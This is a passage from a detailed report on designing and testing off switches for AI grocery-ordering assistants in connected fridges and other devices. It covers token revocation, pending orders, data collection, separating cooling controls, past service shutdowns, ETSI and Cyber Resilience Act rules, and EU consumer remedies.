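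An unused token left after a stop can therefore pay for at most one basket, compared with 42 under the year-long AP2 mandate. But the household's card is still on file, and an assistant that can request a new token for each basket can keep buying indefinitely, so the off switch has to block those requests.

The switch should also close any open checkout. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Documentation* includes a command for cancelling a session, and Adyen, a payments company, notes that cancelling an active session releases the stock the shop had reserved. If the supplier halts the agent without cancelling the session, the shop may keep forty litres of milk reserved for a household that no longer wants it.

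### The "legal kill switch"

Even after a perfect revocation, the household may still have to pay a supermarket that hasn't heard about the stop, if courts apply apparent authority to software. In November 2026, Blycha, Myint and colleagues proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* a "legal kill switch" that deals with both the agent's access and its legal authority, as part of a larger design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA).

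Under AULA, a registry links each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. The agent carries a credential that sets out its authority. Before any transaction goes ahead, a checkpoint called a "legal interlock" compares the transaction with that authority. The household's side and the supermarket's side would each have an interlock.

When the responsible person revokes the agent's authority, the system invalidates the agent's credential and any credentials derived from it, including those of sub-agents. It then notifies the other parties' interlocks, which refuse further transactions. A supermarket that misses the message can rely on the credential only until it expires. The system records when the authority ended and when the agent stopped, which would help a household show which orders came between the two.

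Blycha and colleagues accept that revocation doesn't by itself end apparent authority. They propose a contract in which the supermarket agrees in advance that a revocation counts as notice as soon as the system records it. A supermarket that accepted an order after that would struggle to argue that it had reasonably trusted the agent. Without such a contract, whether a registry entry counts as notice depends on legislation.

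The proposal has serious weaknesses. It works only among participants, so a supermarket without an interlock could keep accepting orders. A sub-agent created outside the system has no derived credential to revoke, and only participating shops would turn it away. Much of the design is also unfinished. Blycha and colleagues have not yet specified the exact format of the messages between organisations or the attacks the system must withstand, and are still running simulations to measure how much harm it prevents.

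AULA also enforces any notice periods in the parties' contract before a revocation takes effect. That may suit two companies whose agents trade with each other, but a household needs an off switch that stops its grocery orders immediately. A consumer version would need to exempt the user's own instruction to stop from any notice period.

A supplier can adopt the best parts of the proposal without waiting for a registry. It can derive every sub-agent's credential from the assistant's, keep expiry times short, and ask each supermarket to confirm in its contract that revoking a credential counts as notice.

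### Four orders in progress

Suppose the household in Germany presses the switch at 20:00 on Tuesday, when the assistant has four orders at different stages. An order is "confirmed" once the supermarket has accepted it. Online shops also send automatic messages that only acknowledge receipt of an order, and the supplier's software must distinguish these from acceptances.

| Order | What deactivation changes | Is there a binding contract? | Does the 14-day right of withdrawal help? |
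|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered on Monday: fresh milk and washing powder | Nothing | Yes | For the washing powder, but not the milk |
| Confirmed for Wednesday: fresh fish and coffee | Nothing automatically; the supplier shows how to cancel | Yes | For the coffee, even before delivery, but not the fish |
| Sent at 19:59, unconfirmed: yoghurt and cheese | The supplier tries to cancel it and does not send it again | Not yet, but the supermarket may still accept | Probably not for the yoghurt, and perhaps for a long-lasting cheese |
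| Planned for Friday: long-life milk | The supplier deletes it | No | Not needed |

The 14 days generally run from delivery, and the household needn't give a reason. The exception for perishable goods rules out fresh milk, but the household could return unopened long-life milk. It would normally get a refund but pay the return postage. The Consumer Rights Directive, which creates the right, also excludes food that a trader delivers to homes on frequent and regular rounds, such as a traditional milk round.

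The supermarket's own cancellation policy matters more for the fish than the right of withdrawal. Many shops let customers cancel until the shop starts packing, so the supplier should show that deadline in its message. The supplier shouldn't cancel the order automatically, because the household may have wanted to stop the assistant and still eat the fish on Wednesday.

The unconfirmed order is the hardest to deal with. An order is usually an offer to buy, and a contract exists only once the supermarket accepts. English law generally lets a buyer withdraw an offer before then. Under German law, an offer that has reached the supermarket generally binds the buyer for as long as a reply would normally take, so the household may need the supermarket to agree to cancel. If the assistant is switched off at 20:00 and the supermarket accepts at 20:03, the contract is still valid.

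When a program gets no reply, it often sends the request again, so an order waiting in a retry queue may go out after the stop. The supplier should empty that queue and use the original order's reference number to ask the supermarket whether it went through. With AP2, the signed receipt shows the outcome, either success with an order number or an error. Until an answer arrives, the fridge's screen should show the order as "unknown".

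### Cameras, microphones and stored data

Even when the assistant is off, the fridge's camera, weight sensors and microphone may keep collecting data. If the camera takes a picture each time someone opens the door, and that happens thirty times a day, the supplier would receive 900 pictures in the month after the assistant is turned off, which few users would expect.

In the EU, the supplier would have difficulty justifying taking pictures of the shelves once the ordering has stopped. The GDPR lets companies process personal data only for specified purposes, and only as much as those purposes require. The supplier no longer needs the pictures to fill a basket, so it would need another purpose, such as letting the household check on its phone whether there is any butter left. That feature should have its own setting, so that the user can decide on it separately. The temperature sensor has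 to keep running because the cooling depends on it.

The microphone has to stay on if the household wants to turn the assistant back on by voice. The simplest solution is to switch the microphone off with the assistant and require a button press to restart them. Someone who can't easily use a button may prefer voice, and then the fridge itself should recognise the wake word and send no recordings to the server. A switch that physically disconnects the microphone is more convincing than a setting on the screen, because the user doesn't have to trust the software.

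Switching the assistant off should not delete its data, because the household may want its shopping list back in a month or need the order history for a dispute. Once the assistant has stopped, the supplier should offer deletion as a separate choice and carry it out fully if the household chooses it. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case alleging, among other things, that the company had kept transcripts of children's conversations with Alexa after parents asked it to delete the recordings.

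### Signs that a stop has failed

In most failures, some activity continues after the screen shows "off". Each sign in the table suggests a likely fault and a way to test for it.

| Sign | Likely fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A new order appears an hour after the stop | An old token still works, or a sub-agent has its own login | Copy the tokens of the assistant and its sub-agents before the stop, then try to order with them afterwards |
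| Friday's basket goes out although the assistant has been off since Tuesday | A timer survived | Schedule an order for ten minutes' time, press the switch, and wait for twenty |
| The same order arrives twice | The software sent an unconfirmed order again | Disconnect a test shop after it receives an order but before it replies, then press the switch |
| The wallet still lists the assistant as able to pay | The supplier didn't cancel the payment mandate | Attempt a €1 payment under the old mandate |
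| The switch fails when the assistant has frozen | The stop relies on the agent to carry it out | Freeze the agent's program on purpose, then press the switch |
| The assistant starts ordering after a factory reset | Only the fridge stored the "off" setting | Turn the assistant off, reset the fridge, and reconnect it |
| The fridge uploads as much data as before | The camera or microphone is still sending | Compare a day's internet traffic before and after the stop |

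A household or a product reviewer can run the timer, reset and traffic tests at home. The other tests require a test shop or access to the supplier's servers, so a reviewer should ask the supplier for the results. The supplier should repeat all the tests after each major update, because a new feature may add a token, timer or sub-agent that the shutdown program doesn't cover.

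## How to keep the device working without its assistant

A right to switch off an assistant, like the one the European Law Institute proposed in 2023, is of little use to a household if exercising it also disables the fridge. After the shutdown sequence has stopped the assistant's ordering, the compressor must still run and the user must still be able to set the temperature. Both depend on design choices the maker's engineers made years earlier.

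In the running example, the fridge's maker should list everything the fridge does, trace what each function needs, and make sure no core function depends on the assistant. This work falls to the maker, not to the software company that supplies the assistant, because the supplier can stop the assistant's commands cleanly but can't keep the compressor running if the maker built it to need them.

### Sorting the functions

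The list should include functions people don't usually think of as features, such as the light and the door alarm. Most functions on the list are easy to sort into core and non-core. A function is core if people buy the fridge for it and a properly designed fridge can do it without the assistant.

| Function | Sorted as | What it needs | With the assistant off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling to a set temperature | Core | Sensor, controller, compressor | Continues |
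| Changing the temperature | Core | A control on the fridge | Continues |
| Light, door alarm, high-temperature alarm | Core | Switch, sensor, buzzer | Continue |
| Fixed energy-saving mode | Disputed, then core | Controller and a timer | Continues |
| Moving cooling to hours of cheap electricity | Disputed, then dependent | Network, price data, the assistant's planning | Stops |
| Warning that the spinach is going off | Disputed, then dependent | Camera, an AI model, usually a server | Stops |
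| Showing the shelves on a phone | Connected, but not dependent | Camera, network, the maker's app | The user decides |
| Ordering groceries | Dependent | Everything the assistant uses | Stops |

Energy saving and spoilage alerts are disputed because each name covers two functions. A fridge can save some electricity by running a fixed programme at night, which needs only a timer, but following hourly electricity prices requires a network connection and a plan. Makers tend to blur the two functions. One fridge panel in Samsung's *Main panel, Cooling Off Mode, and Sabbath Mode* has an item called "AI Energy Mode", and a buyer can't tell from the name how much of the saving would remain without the AI.

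Likewise, only some spoilage alerts need an AI model. Recognising wilted spinach does, but a buzzer that sounds when the inside of the fridge passes 8 °C needs only a sensor. Households relied on such alarms long before fridges had cameras.

The maker should keep splitting a disputed function until each part clearly belongs to either the device's core or the assistant. If a part is still hard to classify, it is safer to treat it as core when losing it could spoil food or hurt someone.

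### Tracing what each function needs

For each function, the maker should record which processor it runs on and whether it needs a network, an account, a cloud service or a licence. The record must cover every step the function depends on. Suppose a user wants to lower a fridge's temperature from 4 °C to 2 °C for fresh fish. They touch the screen, which runs on the assistant's processor. The screen requires a login, which the maker's server checks. The server then stores the new setting and sends it back to the controller in the fridge. The fridge can keep cooling without any of these steps, but the user can't change the temperature if one of them fails.

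Each extra link also makes the function less reliable. If a function needs four services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four are working at once 0.999⁴ ≈ 99.6% of the time, so the function is down for about 35 hours a year. Many short interruptions would be a nuisance, but a single 35-hour outage would spoil the food in a fridge that needs those services to cool.

Design documents will miss some dependencies, so engineers should also take things away one at a time and see what breaks. They can unplug the router, sign out of the account, block the assistant's server, let a test licence expire and kill the assistant's program. They should restart the fridge during each test. A fridge with no clock battery may start up with the date set to 1970 and then reject a valid security certificate because the date looks wrong. This fault appears only when the power and the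 internet fail together, which is common because a power cut usually stops the router too.

### Separating the cooling

The most dependable arrangement is to give cooling its own controller, a small chip that reads the temperature sensor and switches the compressor on and off. The assistant can run on a larger processor behind the screen or on a server, and it sends the controller requests such as "set 3 °C". The controller accepts only temperatures within a fixed range, and it keeps its current setting if no request comes.

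The controller also needs a default temperature in its own memory, for example 4 °C. Without one, a fridge that loses its settings has to get them from a server. The controller should also store the household's chosen temperature locally, so that a power cut doesn't reset the fridge from 3 °C to 4 °C.

The device also needs manual controls to work without its assistant. Two buttons and a small display are enough to raise, lower and read the temperature. They should connect directly to the controller, because buttons that send their signals through the assistant's processor would stop working when it is switched off.

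#### Handing over from the assistant

Switching the assistant off can make things worse if the controller is left with a bad setting. Suppose the assistant let the fridge rise to 8 °C at 18:00 to avoid expensive electricity, planning to cool it again at 21:00, and the user switches the assistant off at 19:00. If the controller keeps the last setting, the fridge stays at 8 °C indefinitely.

The controller should therefore check the inherited setting against a safe range, perhaps 2 °C to 5 °C. Because 8 °C is outside that range, the controller goes back to the last temperature a person chose, or to the default if nobody has chosen one. A setting of 3 °C can stay. If the food has been too warm for long, the display should show how long, since only the household can decide whether to keep the chicken.

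Temporary modes need the same care. If the assistant is switched off after starting a rapid-cooling mode for a large delivery, and nothing else ends that mode, the lettuce freezes. The controller should run its own timer for every such mode and return to normal cooling when the time is up.

*The AI Risk Nobody In Consumer Electronics Is Talking About*, an opinion piece in the trade magazine TWICE, describes a harder case, in which a home agent misreads data from a faulty thermostat and turns the heating up to dangerous levels. Switching off the agent doesn't repair the thermostat, and a local controller that reads the same faulty sensor could repeat the mistake. Where overheating or freezing could hurt someone, the device needs a second sensor or a mechanical cut-out that works without software.

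### Sabbath mode as a precedent

For years, fridge makers have sold models with a similar separation for customers who observe the Jewish Sabbath. Religious law restricts operating electrical devices on that day, which can include opening a door that turns on a light. In Sabbath mode, according to Samsung, the panel and lights stop responding to button presses and door openings while the fridge and freezer keep cooling. The mode lasts 85 hours, long enough for a two-day holiday followed directly by a Sabbath.

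Two details of the mode are useful to someone designing an off switch. The user turns it on at the fridge by holding a combination of buttons for a few seconds, though some models also allow it through an app. Samsung says the mode stays on after a power failure, so the fridge must store the user's choice and resume cooling without anyone touching the panel. It should do the same when the assistant is off.

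Sabbath mode is a limited precedent. Not every Samsung model has it, and it ends by itself after 85 hours, whereas deactivation has to last until the user reverses it. It also disables the temperature buttons, which an off switch should leave working. And it doesn't prove that the panel and the compressor have separate processors, because one program could ignore the buttons and run the cooling. But it does make it hard for a maker, at least one that already sells a fridge with this mode, to argue that a fridge can't keep cooling while its interface is out of service.

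### How separation fails

The most basic weakness is a shared processor. If one chip runs both the assistant and the cooling, an assistant that fills the memory can stall the temperature control, and an off switch that halts the chip also halts the cooling. A maker that can't afford a second chip can reserve memory and processing time for the cooling program and add a watchdog, a simple circuit that restarts the program if it freezes. This is weaker than using two chips, since a hardware fault still stops both programs. ETSI (2020), a European standards body, recommends a related precaution for security reasons: running software with the fewest privileges it needs. Under that rule, a grocery assistant would not have permission to stop the compressor, because it doesn't need it.

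*Cloud-only settings* leave the device running but stuck in its last state. Testers can easily miss this, because the device seems to work normally until someone tries to change the temperature.

A *required login* has a similar effect, though often not until later. The panel works on the day of purchase because the household has just created an account. If the household cancels the assistant's subscription two years later and the supplier closes the account, nobody can log in to the panel. Anyone standing in front of the fridge should be able to set its temperature without identifying themselves.

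Some controllers depend on a signal from the assistant. For example, an engineer might program a fridge's compressor to run only while a message arrives every minute to confirm that the main software is working. That check suits ordering, because purchases should stop if the messages stop. But cooling should continue without them, so the maker needs a different rule for each.

The last failure occurs when the supplier changes its terms and a notice covers the fridge's screen until the user taps "accept". A user who has just switched the assistant off has good reason to refuse, but can't reach the temperature control without accepting. The supplier can require acceptance before the user turns the assistant back on, but it should not be able to block the rest of the screen.

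### What happened when services ended

There are no well-documented cases of a fridge that stopped working because a household switched off its shopping agent, since such agents are new. The closest evidence comes from devices whose makers closed a service or whose servers failed.

Revolv sold a $299 hub that let one phone app control light bulbs, locks, sound systems and thermostats from different makers. The hub relied partly on a cloud service. Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google's parent, bought Revolv in October 2014 and stopped selling the hub. In February 2016, Nest announced that the hub and app would stop working on 15 May. *Nest's Meager Response To Revolv Users Falls Short* (Pressman, 2016) reported this as 75 days' notice. Nest shut the service down on 19 June instead, according to a letter from the FTC (2016), the US consumer protection agency.

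Arlo Gilbert, who used a Revolv hub for his lights and music system, wrote that his landscape lighting would stop turning on and off and his security lights would stop reacting to motion, according to the trade publication CE Pro. The lamps weren't damaged, and people could still operate them by other means. But the hub had no purpose besides controlling such devices, so it was fully bricked even though its hardware still worked.

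The FTC's staff were concerned that reasonable buyers would not expect the device to stop working and could not have avoided the harm, but they closed the case without action, partly because Nest was giving refunds. A CE Pro article called the outcry "a little melodramatic" and suggested that buyers take their chances and choose more safely next time. Buyers would find that advice hard to follow if, as the article concedes, they certainly wouldn't know beforehand.

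Best Buy, an American electronics chain, closed the platform behind its Insignia smart products on 6 November 2019. This is a better comparison because several devices lost the same service at once. The Register (2019) reported that the affected products included plugs, light switches, security cameras and a freezer, and that customers could apply for partial compensation.

The freezer fared best, losing its app but staying cold. Best Buy promised that it would "retain all normal freezer functions", as Statt (2019) reported for The Verge. The in-wall light switch kept its manual button, and existing timers kept working, according to GearBrain. But Digital Trends found that owners of the plugs and switches could no longer change settings or schedules, another case of the cloud-only failure. A lamp set in October to come on at 17:00 would therefore still come on at 17:00 in June. The camera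 stopped working completely.

These differences follow from where each function ran. The freezer's thermostat and the switch's button worked locally, the timers ran locally but could be edited only through the service, and the camera needed the service for everything. Models that also worked with Apple's HomeKit kept their wireless control because they had a second interface that didn't pass through Best Buy. A fridge maker could get the same protection by supporting a common standard for local control.

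In the third case, the failure was temporary. On 20 October 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services, which runs servers for other companies, disrupted beds made by Eight Sleep. The company sells a mattress cover that heats or cools the sleeper with water and is controlled through an app and the company's servers. Owners complained that their beds stayed too warm or that their motorised bases were stuck in a raised position. They could still lie on the mattress, but they had lost the temperature control that made it expensive. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and the company added a way to control the bed over Bluetooth during an outage, which it could have built earlier.

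These customers lost a service they wanted to keep, and none of them had switched off an agent. Switching off an agent is easier to handle in one way, because the supplier's servers are still running and can help with an orderly handover. But a compressor that needs a response from a program to keep running will stop when the response doesn't arrive, whether the cause is a bankruptcy, an outage or a person pressing a button.

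### ETSI's standard on losing the network

The main European standard for connected household devices, ETSI EN 303 645, covers the network part of this problem. Provision 5.9-2 of the June 2020 version recommends that devices keep running, with their local functions intact, when they lose their network connection, and that they "recover cleanly" after a power cut. ETSI explains that recovering cleanly normally means resuming connections and functions in the same state or a better one. ETSI (2024) kept this wording in a parallel specification in January 2024.

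ETSI's standard *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (adopted 11 September 2024) defines a device as "isolable" if removing it from its network causes it to lose only functions related to that connection "and not to its main function". In the standard's example, someone removes a smart fridge's networked touchscreen and the contents stay chilled. A household needs something very close to this from an off switch.

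However, provision 5.9-2 uses the word "should", which marks a recommendation in ETSI's standards. *Consumer IoT*, from the German cybersecurity office (BSI), also describes the standard as voluntary for manufacturers. A manufacturer that claims to follow the standard must still record a justification for every recommendation it doesn't meet. It would struggle to justify a fridge that can't stay cold without the internet, and a reviewer can ask to see the record.

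A fridge can also meet the recommendation and still stop cooling when the assistant is switched off, even with the router on. This happens if the assistant's program runs inside the fridge and the controller needs its signal to run the compressor. Unplugging the router leaves both the program and the compressor running, so a test for network loss would not reveal the fault. A tester has to switch off the assistant as well.

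### Essential functions under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) goes further because it is binding. It sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including connected fridges. Annex I requires manufacturers to "protect the availability of essential and basic functions, also after an incident", including by guarding against attacks that overload a system.

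The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act on 23 October 2024 and published it on 20 November, and it entered into force on 10 December. It takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*. A fridge put on the market before then will generally fall outside these requirements unless the maker substantially modifies it.

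The Act doesn't define "essential and basic functions", but any sensible reading includes a fridge's cooling. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a user switches the assistant off. An "incident" is a security event, such as an attack that takes down a server, so switching off the assistant isn't one. The phrase "also after an incident" suggests that the duty applies at other times too, but the Act is about cybersecurity, so a court might not apply it to a badly designed off switch. In practice, a fridge that keeps cooling after an attack on the assistant's server already has most of the separation from the assistant that it needs to keep cooling when the user turns the assistant off.

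The Act also discourages makers from moving core functions to the cloud. If a product can't perform one of its functions without remote processing that the manufacturer designed or commissioned, the European Union counts that processing as part of the product. So a maker whose fridge needs such a server to change its temperature must secure the server to the same requirements as the fridge. Cloud services that someone else designs outside the maker's responsibility don't count, so the assistant's server in the running example might not be part of the fridge.

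A draft ETSI standard from July 2026 may lead to a more precise rule for assistants themselves. *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* covers products that take requests in ordinary language and then give access to services or control devices in the home, which could well include a fridge assistant that accepts spoken orders. Any product claimed to meet the standard would have to keep time-sensitive functions working locally when the connection fails, if those functions don't need the network. Its hardware would also have to resume working as soon as power returns.

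CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards* gives September to November 2026 as the expected approval period for this and related drafts. Makers won't have to follow the finished standard, but once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, a product that complies with it will be presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act.

### A 24-hour cooling test

A household or reviewer can check that a fridge still cools with its assistant switched off by running a temperature logger and a plug-in power meter for a day. Lights and noise are poor evidence of cooling, because Samsung's shop mode, which retailers use for display models, runs the lights and fan while the compressors stay off.

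The tester removes the food, places the logger in a glass of water on the middle shelf, and sets the fridge to 4 °C. Water warms and cools slowly, as food does, while the air temperature jumps whenever the door opens. The logger records the temperature every minute, which gives 1,440 readings in a day. Logging the previous day with the assistant on also helps, because if the fridge was already running at 6 °C, switching off the assistant didn't cause the problem.

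1. At hour 0, press "Stop ordering" and leave the router on.
2. At hour 8, unplug the router.
3. At hour 16, unplug the fridge for ten minutes, then restore its power with the router still unplugged.
4. At hour 24, lower the setting to 3 °C with the controls on the fridge, and check that the temperature follows over the next few hours.

The order of the steps matters because the third reveals faults that the second does not. A controller may keep its setting in temporary memory for weeks and need the server only when it restarts.

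A reasonable pass mark is an average temperature between 3 °C and 5 °C in each eight-hour stage, and a compressor that restarts within 15 minutes of the power returning. The compressor needn't restart immediately, because makers often build in a delay of a few minutes to protect it. The table shows invented results for three fridges.

| Stage | Fridge A | Fridge B | Fridge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–8: assistant off, router on | 4.0 °C | 4.0 °C | 4.0 °C |
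| Hours 8–16: assistant off, router off | 4.1 °C | 4.1 °C | 4.1 °C |
| Hours 16–24: after the power cut, router off | 4.1 °C | 8.1 °C | 6.5 °C |
| Average for the whole day | 4.1 °C | 5.4 °C | 4.9 °C |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Fridge B's compressor never restarts because its controller is waiting for the server. The water warms by about 1 °C an hour and reaches 12 °C by the end. Fridge C restarts, but it loses the household's setting and returns to the factory default of 7 °C. Its average temperature for the whole day is still below 5 °C, so the tester should judge each stage separately.

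The US government advises that an unopened fridge keeps food safe for about four hours without power, after which people should throw out perishables such as meat and milk. Fridge B passes that limit at hour 20. In real use, a ten-minute power cut at 23:00 would leave it without cooling for eight hours, twice the limit, until someone opened the door at 07:00. The same power cut would do no harm to an ordinary fridge.

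Four hours is too long a limit for passing, because the power cut may use up most of that time. After a cut of three and a half hours, a fridge has half an hour left to start cooling again.

### Devices that are harder to separate

#### Heating

Unlike a fridge, a heating system has no single temperature range that is safe all year. Turning the heat off is harmless in July but can burst pipes in January, so deactivating the assistant should not simply stop everything it controls. The local thermostat should take over, using the last setting the household chose itself and a minimum temperature, perhaps 7 °C, to protect the pipes.

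A heating controller also has to store who made each change, as well as the new temperature. If the assistant wrongly classed the house as empty and lowered the heating to 12 °C, the thermostat should restore the usual 20 °C. If a person chose 12 °C before leaving on holiday, the thermostat should keep that setting. The range check that works for a fridge can't distinguish these cases, because the temperature is the same in both.

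#### Cars

An agent in a car might book charging stops and pay for parking. Switching it off should not affect the driving, lights, wipers or demister, and those controls should never depend on a voice command. If the car is charging when the user presses "off", the agent should buy nothing further. Stopping the current charge could strand the driver, so it is better to let that session finish unless the driver ends it.

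Automated driving is different because the software is driving the car, so it can't just stop at once. Under the UN rules on automated lane keeping, the car asks the driver to take over and normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in that time. A driver who wants control sooner can take it by steering or braking. The car therefore needs separate controls for the agent that spends money and the system that steers, and switching off the agent must not affect the steering.

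#### Companion robots

A robot that talks with a child or an isolated adult may have almost no core function, because people buy it for the assistant. In December 2024 Embodied, which made an $800 children's robot called Moxie, announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working because their conversation relied on a cloud service. A second controller would not have preserved the friendship the children thought they had with the robot.

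The off switch is meant to stop actions with outside effects, and conversation mostly has none. If the robot also orders batteries or messages relatives, the user should be able to stop those actions and keep talking to it. If the user turns off conversation too, the robot should stop moving without falling over, and it can keep simple local features such as playing stored stories. The maker should tell buyers before the sale how little will work with the assistant off, because no engineering can make the loss small for this product.

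#### Products with no other interface

Some lamps and speakers have no controls except the assistant. Switching it off leaves their core functions intact in theory, but users can't reach them. These lamps need a switch, and the speakers need volume buttons and a way to play music from a phone or a cable. For the assistants it covers, ETSI's draft already requires a physical control on the device, which must be the only way to re-enable a microphone or camera that the user has disabled. A maker that has to fit this control anyway can add one or two more at little cost.

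### What separation costs

Separate controllers, buttons and tests cost money. If the extra parts add €4 to a fridge, and €300,000 of engineering is spread over 150,000 fridges, the total is €6 per fridge. If a full fridge holds €150 of food, preventing one lost load for every 25 fridges over their lifetimes would cover that cost. This estimate counts only food, not spoiled medicine, repair visits or angry customers. The real cost may be lower, because a fridge with a touchscreen often already has a separate compressor board, and the maker only has to stop that board from depending on the screen.

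The stronger objection is that separation could make the fridge less efficient, because an assistant with full control of the compressor might save more electricity than a simple controller. But the narrow connection still lets the assistant decide when to cool and choose any temperature within the safe range. It only stops the assistant from going outside that range, where saving electricity would mean keeping the food too warm.

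Adding €6 to a cheap device, such as a €15 smart plug, would be excessive. A plug can work without its assistant if it has one manual button, a timer in its own memory, and some way to change the timer without a server. The Insignia products had roughly the first two.

Keeping the fridge's controls separate from the assistant also helps households that never use the off switch. Fridges tend to outlast their software, so the screen and AI features may stop working years before the compressor wears out. Consumer Reports' *When Will Your Smart Appliance Turn Dumb?* (2024) found that most makers don't tell buyers how long an appliance will stay securely connected. When the supplier ends support for the assistant, a fridge with its own controller and buttons keeps working as an ordinary fridge.

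## What a buyer can claim when switching off disables the device

Suppose the household bought its fridge from an electronics shop in Germany for €1,000. Eight months later, someone presses "Stop ordering" and the compressor stops as well. Under EU law, the household's main claim is against the shop, even though the shop designed neither the fridge nor the assistant. The household can usually demand a repair or replacement, and can ask for money back if that fails. A claim for spoiled food is separate and often against the maker.

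Embedded assistants are too new for courts to have settled how these rules apply to them, so much of the analysis below extends general sales law to a new kind of fault.

### Digital element or separate service

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/771* (2019) covers sales of goods, and its *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital content and digital services. Both apply to shops and suppliers through national law, so a household in Germany relies on the German civil code.

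The sales directive also covers software in "goods with digital elements", where the absence of the software "would prevent the goods from performing their functions". A fridge that can't cool without its assistant easily fits this definition, so sales law covers the assistant. Oddly, if the fridge is better designed and cools without its assistant, the assistant may instead be a separate digital service under Directive 2019/770.

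In its 2023 interim report, the European Law Institute considered a coffee machine that can make coffee without the assistant that reorders its pods. The institute doubted that a buyer's personal reasons for choosing that machine would make the assistant essential. It still concluded that any assistant supplied as part of a product should count as a digital element, and it asked legislators to say so explicitly. Otherwise, buyers could lose protection under sales law simply because a product works without its assistant.

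This classification matters less when the fridge stops cooling, because a fridge is a "good" with or without software and has to do what fridges normally do. It matters more when the assistant itself is faulty and the household wants to return the whole fridge, or when an update causes the fault after delivery.

### Who answers for a third party's assistant

The shop is liable for the software company's assistant if the assistant is a digital element that came with the fridge under the sales contract. If it is unclear whether the sale included the assistant, the sales directive presumes that it did. This holds even if the household accepted the software company's terms on the fridge's screen.

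Advertising can also make software part of a sale. In one of the European Union's examples, a smart TV's advertising mentions a particular video app, so the seller is responsible for that app. But if the household had chosen the assistant from an app store months after buying the fridge, it would have a separate contract with the software company. The household would then complain to that company about bad orders, while the shop would remain responsible for a fridge that was defective on delivery.

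The European Law Institute favours making the shop liable because a household usually can't tell whether the fridge or the assistant caused a fault. Without such a rule, the shop and the software company could each keep sending the household to the other.

Sellers are liable for missing or faulty updates, but they usually can't supply the updates themselves. Sein and Ebers (2021) summarise an article by Piia Kalamees on this problem in an editorial for the *Journal of Intellectual Property, Information Technology and Electronic Commerce Law*. A shop can try to recover its costs from whoever caused the fault further up the supply chain, under rules that each country sets. Kalamees suggests restricting standard terms that remove this right. A shop should therefore check its contract with the maker before stocking fridges with assistants.

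### What a buyer may reasonably expect

Goods must match what the contract promises, be fit for their normal purposes, and have the qualities that are normal for such goods and that a buyer can reasonably expect. A fridge that doesn't cool fails this test, and one whose temperature the user can't change probably does too, since even cheap fridges have a dial.

The shop's best answer is that the fridge does cool and the household switched off a part it needs, just as a buyer can't complain that a fridge stops when it is unplugged. But the household pressed a control marked "Stop ordering", and an ordinary buyer has no reason to think cooling depends on ordering. The shop also can't solve the problem by telling the household to leave the assistant on, because then the household has no usable off switch.

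Technical standards help determine whether a device is fit for normal use. The household could cite ETSI's recommendation on losing the network, but it would not be conclusive because it is voluntary and doesn't cover switching off an assistant.

The European Law Institute adds that if it is normal for AI assistants to sometimes act outside their expected limits, suppliers should build in extra monitoring and "emergency brakes". This answers a defence that suppliers might raise, that a buyer can't reasonably expect better because all AI assistants do this. The institute also thinks that breaking a design requirement would be strong evidence that the product doesn't conform to the contract, even if the requirement were not a formal technical standard.

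The European Law Institute's 2025 model rules would create such a requirement if a legislature adopted them. A household could argue that it lacks the control over the assistant that Article 6 is meant to preserve if switching the assistant off also stops the cooling. But the rules mainly address the assistant and its contracts. At the institute's webinar, Sørensen also described provisions on conflicts of interest and on warning users about problematic traders, but neither settles what happens when a fridge stops cooling.

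### Time limits and proof

The shop is liable for a fault that existed at delivery and shows up within two years. Countries can set longer periods. Spain and Sweden allow three years, and in the Netherlands the period depends on how long such goods normally last.

If the maker built the dependence into the fridge, the fault existed on the day of delivery, even if the buyer didn't notice it until they first used the off switch. The table shows how the date of discovery affects a claim in Germany.

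| First use of the off switch | What the household must prove | Claim against the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | That the fridge doesn't cool with the assistant off | Yes, unless the shop proves that the fridge conformed at delivery |
| Month 18 | That the fridge doesn't cool, and that the fault existed at delivery | Yes, if the household can prove both |
| Month 30 | Usually irrelevant | Usually too late |

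Proving that the fault existed at delivery is easier here than with a broken part, because every fridge of the same model should have the same fault. An expert can unpack a new one, switch off its assistant and measure the temperature. The new fridge must run the software that the household's fridge came with, so the household should note the version before accepting any update. A temperature log that shows 4 °C with the assistant on and 12 °C with it off is good evidence that the fault exists.

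A household should try the off switch soon after buying the fridge, while the burden of proof is still on the shop. It should also report any fault promptly, because some countries set a deadline for doing so, which must be at least two months after the buyer detects the fault.

A longer period applies if the sales contract provides for continuous supply of a digital element for more than two years. If the price of the fridge included three years of the ordering service, the shop would be liable for faults in the service throughout those three years and would have to prove that the service conformed. A household whose fridge stopped cooling in month 30 could argue that the service caused the failure.

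### Which remedy comes first

The household first chooses between repair and replacement. The shop can refuse the chosen option if it is impossible or would cost disproportionately more than the other. If every fridge of that model has the same fault, replacement won't help, so the realistic remedy is a repair, such as a software update or a new control board that separates the cooling from the assistant.

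The repair must be free, and the shop must complete it within a reasonable time, which the European Union describes as the shortest time necessary. If the shop refuses or fails to repair the device, the household can demand a price reduction or end the contract. The household can do either without waiting for a repair if the fault is serious enough, for example if it severely affects normal use and the household can't be expected to trust a repair. A complete loss of cooling could qualify, especially if one repair has already failed.

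A buyer can't end the contract over a minor fault. Losing all cooling is obviously not minor, but a fridge fixed at 4 °C is a closer case, because many households rarely change the temperature. If the fault is minor, the household can still get a price reduction:

refund = price paid × (1 − value with the fault ÷ value without the fault)

Suppose the household paid €1,000 in a sale for a fridge worth €1,200, and the fridge is worth €900 without a working temperature control. The refund is €1,000 × (1 − 900 ÷ 1,200) = €250.

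Few people will go to court over €250. Sein and Ebers report that Hugh Beale made a similar point about digital services, where claims are often so small that enforcement by public bodies matters more. A consumer association could be well placed to act, because one test could establish the fault for every buyer of the same model.

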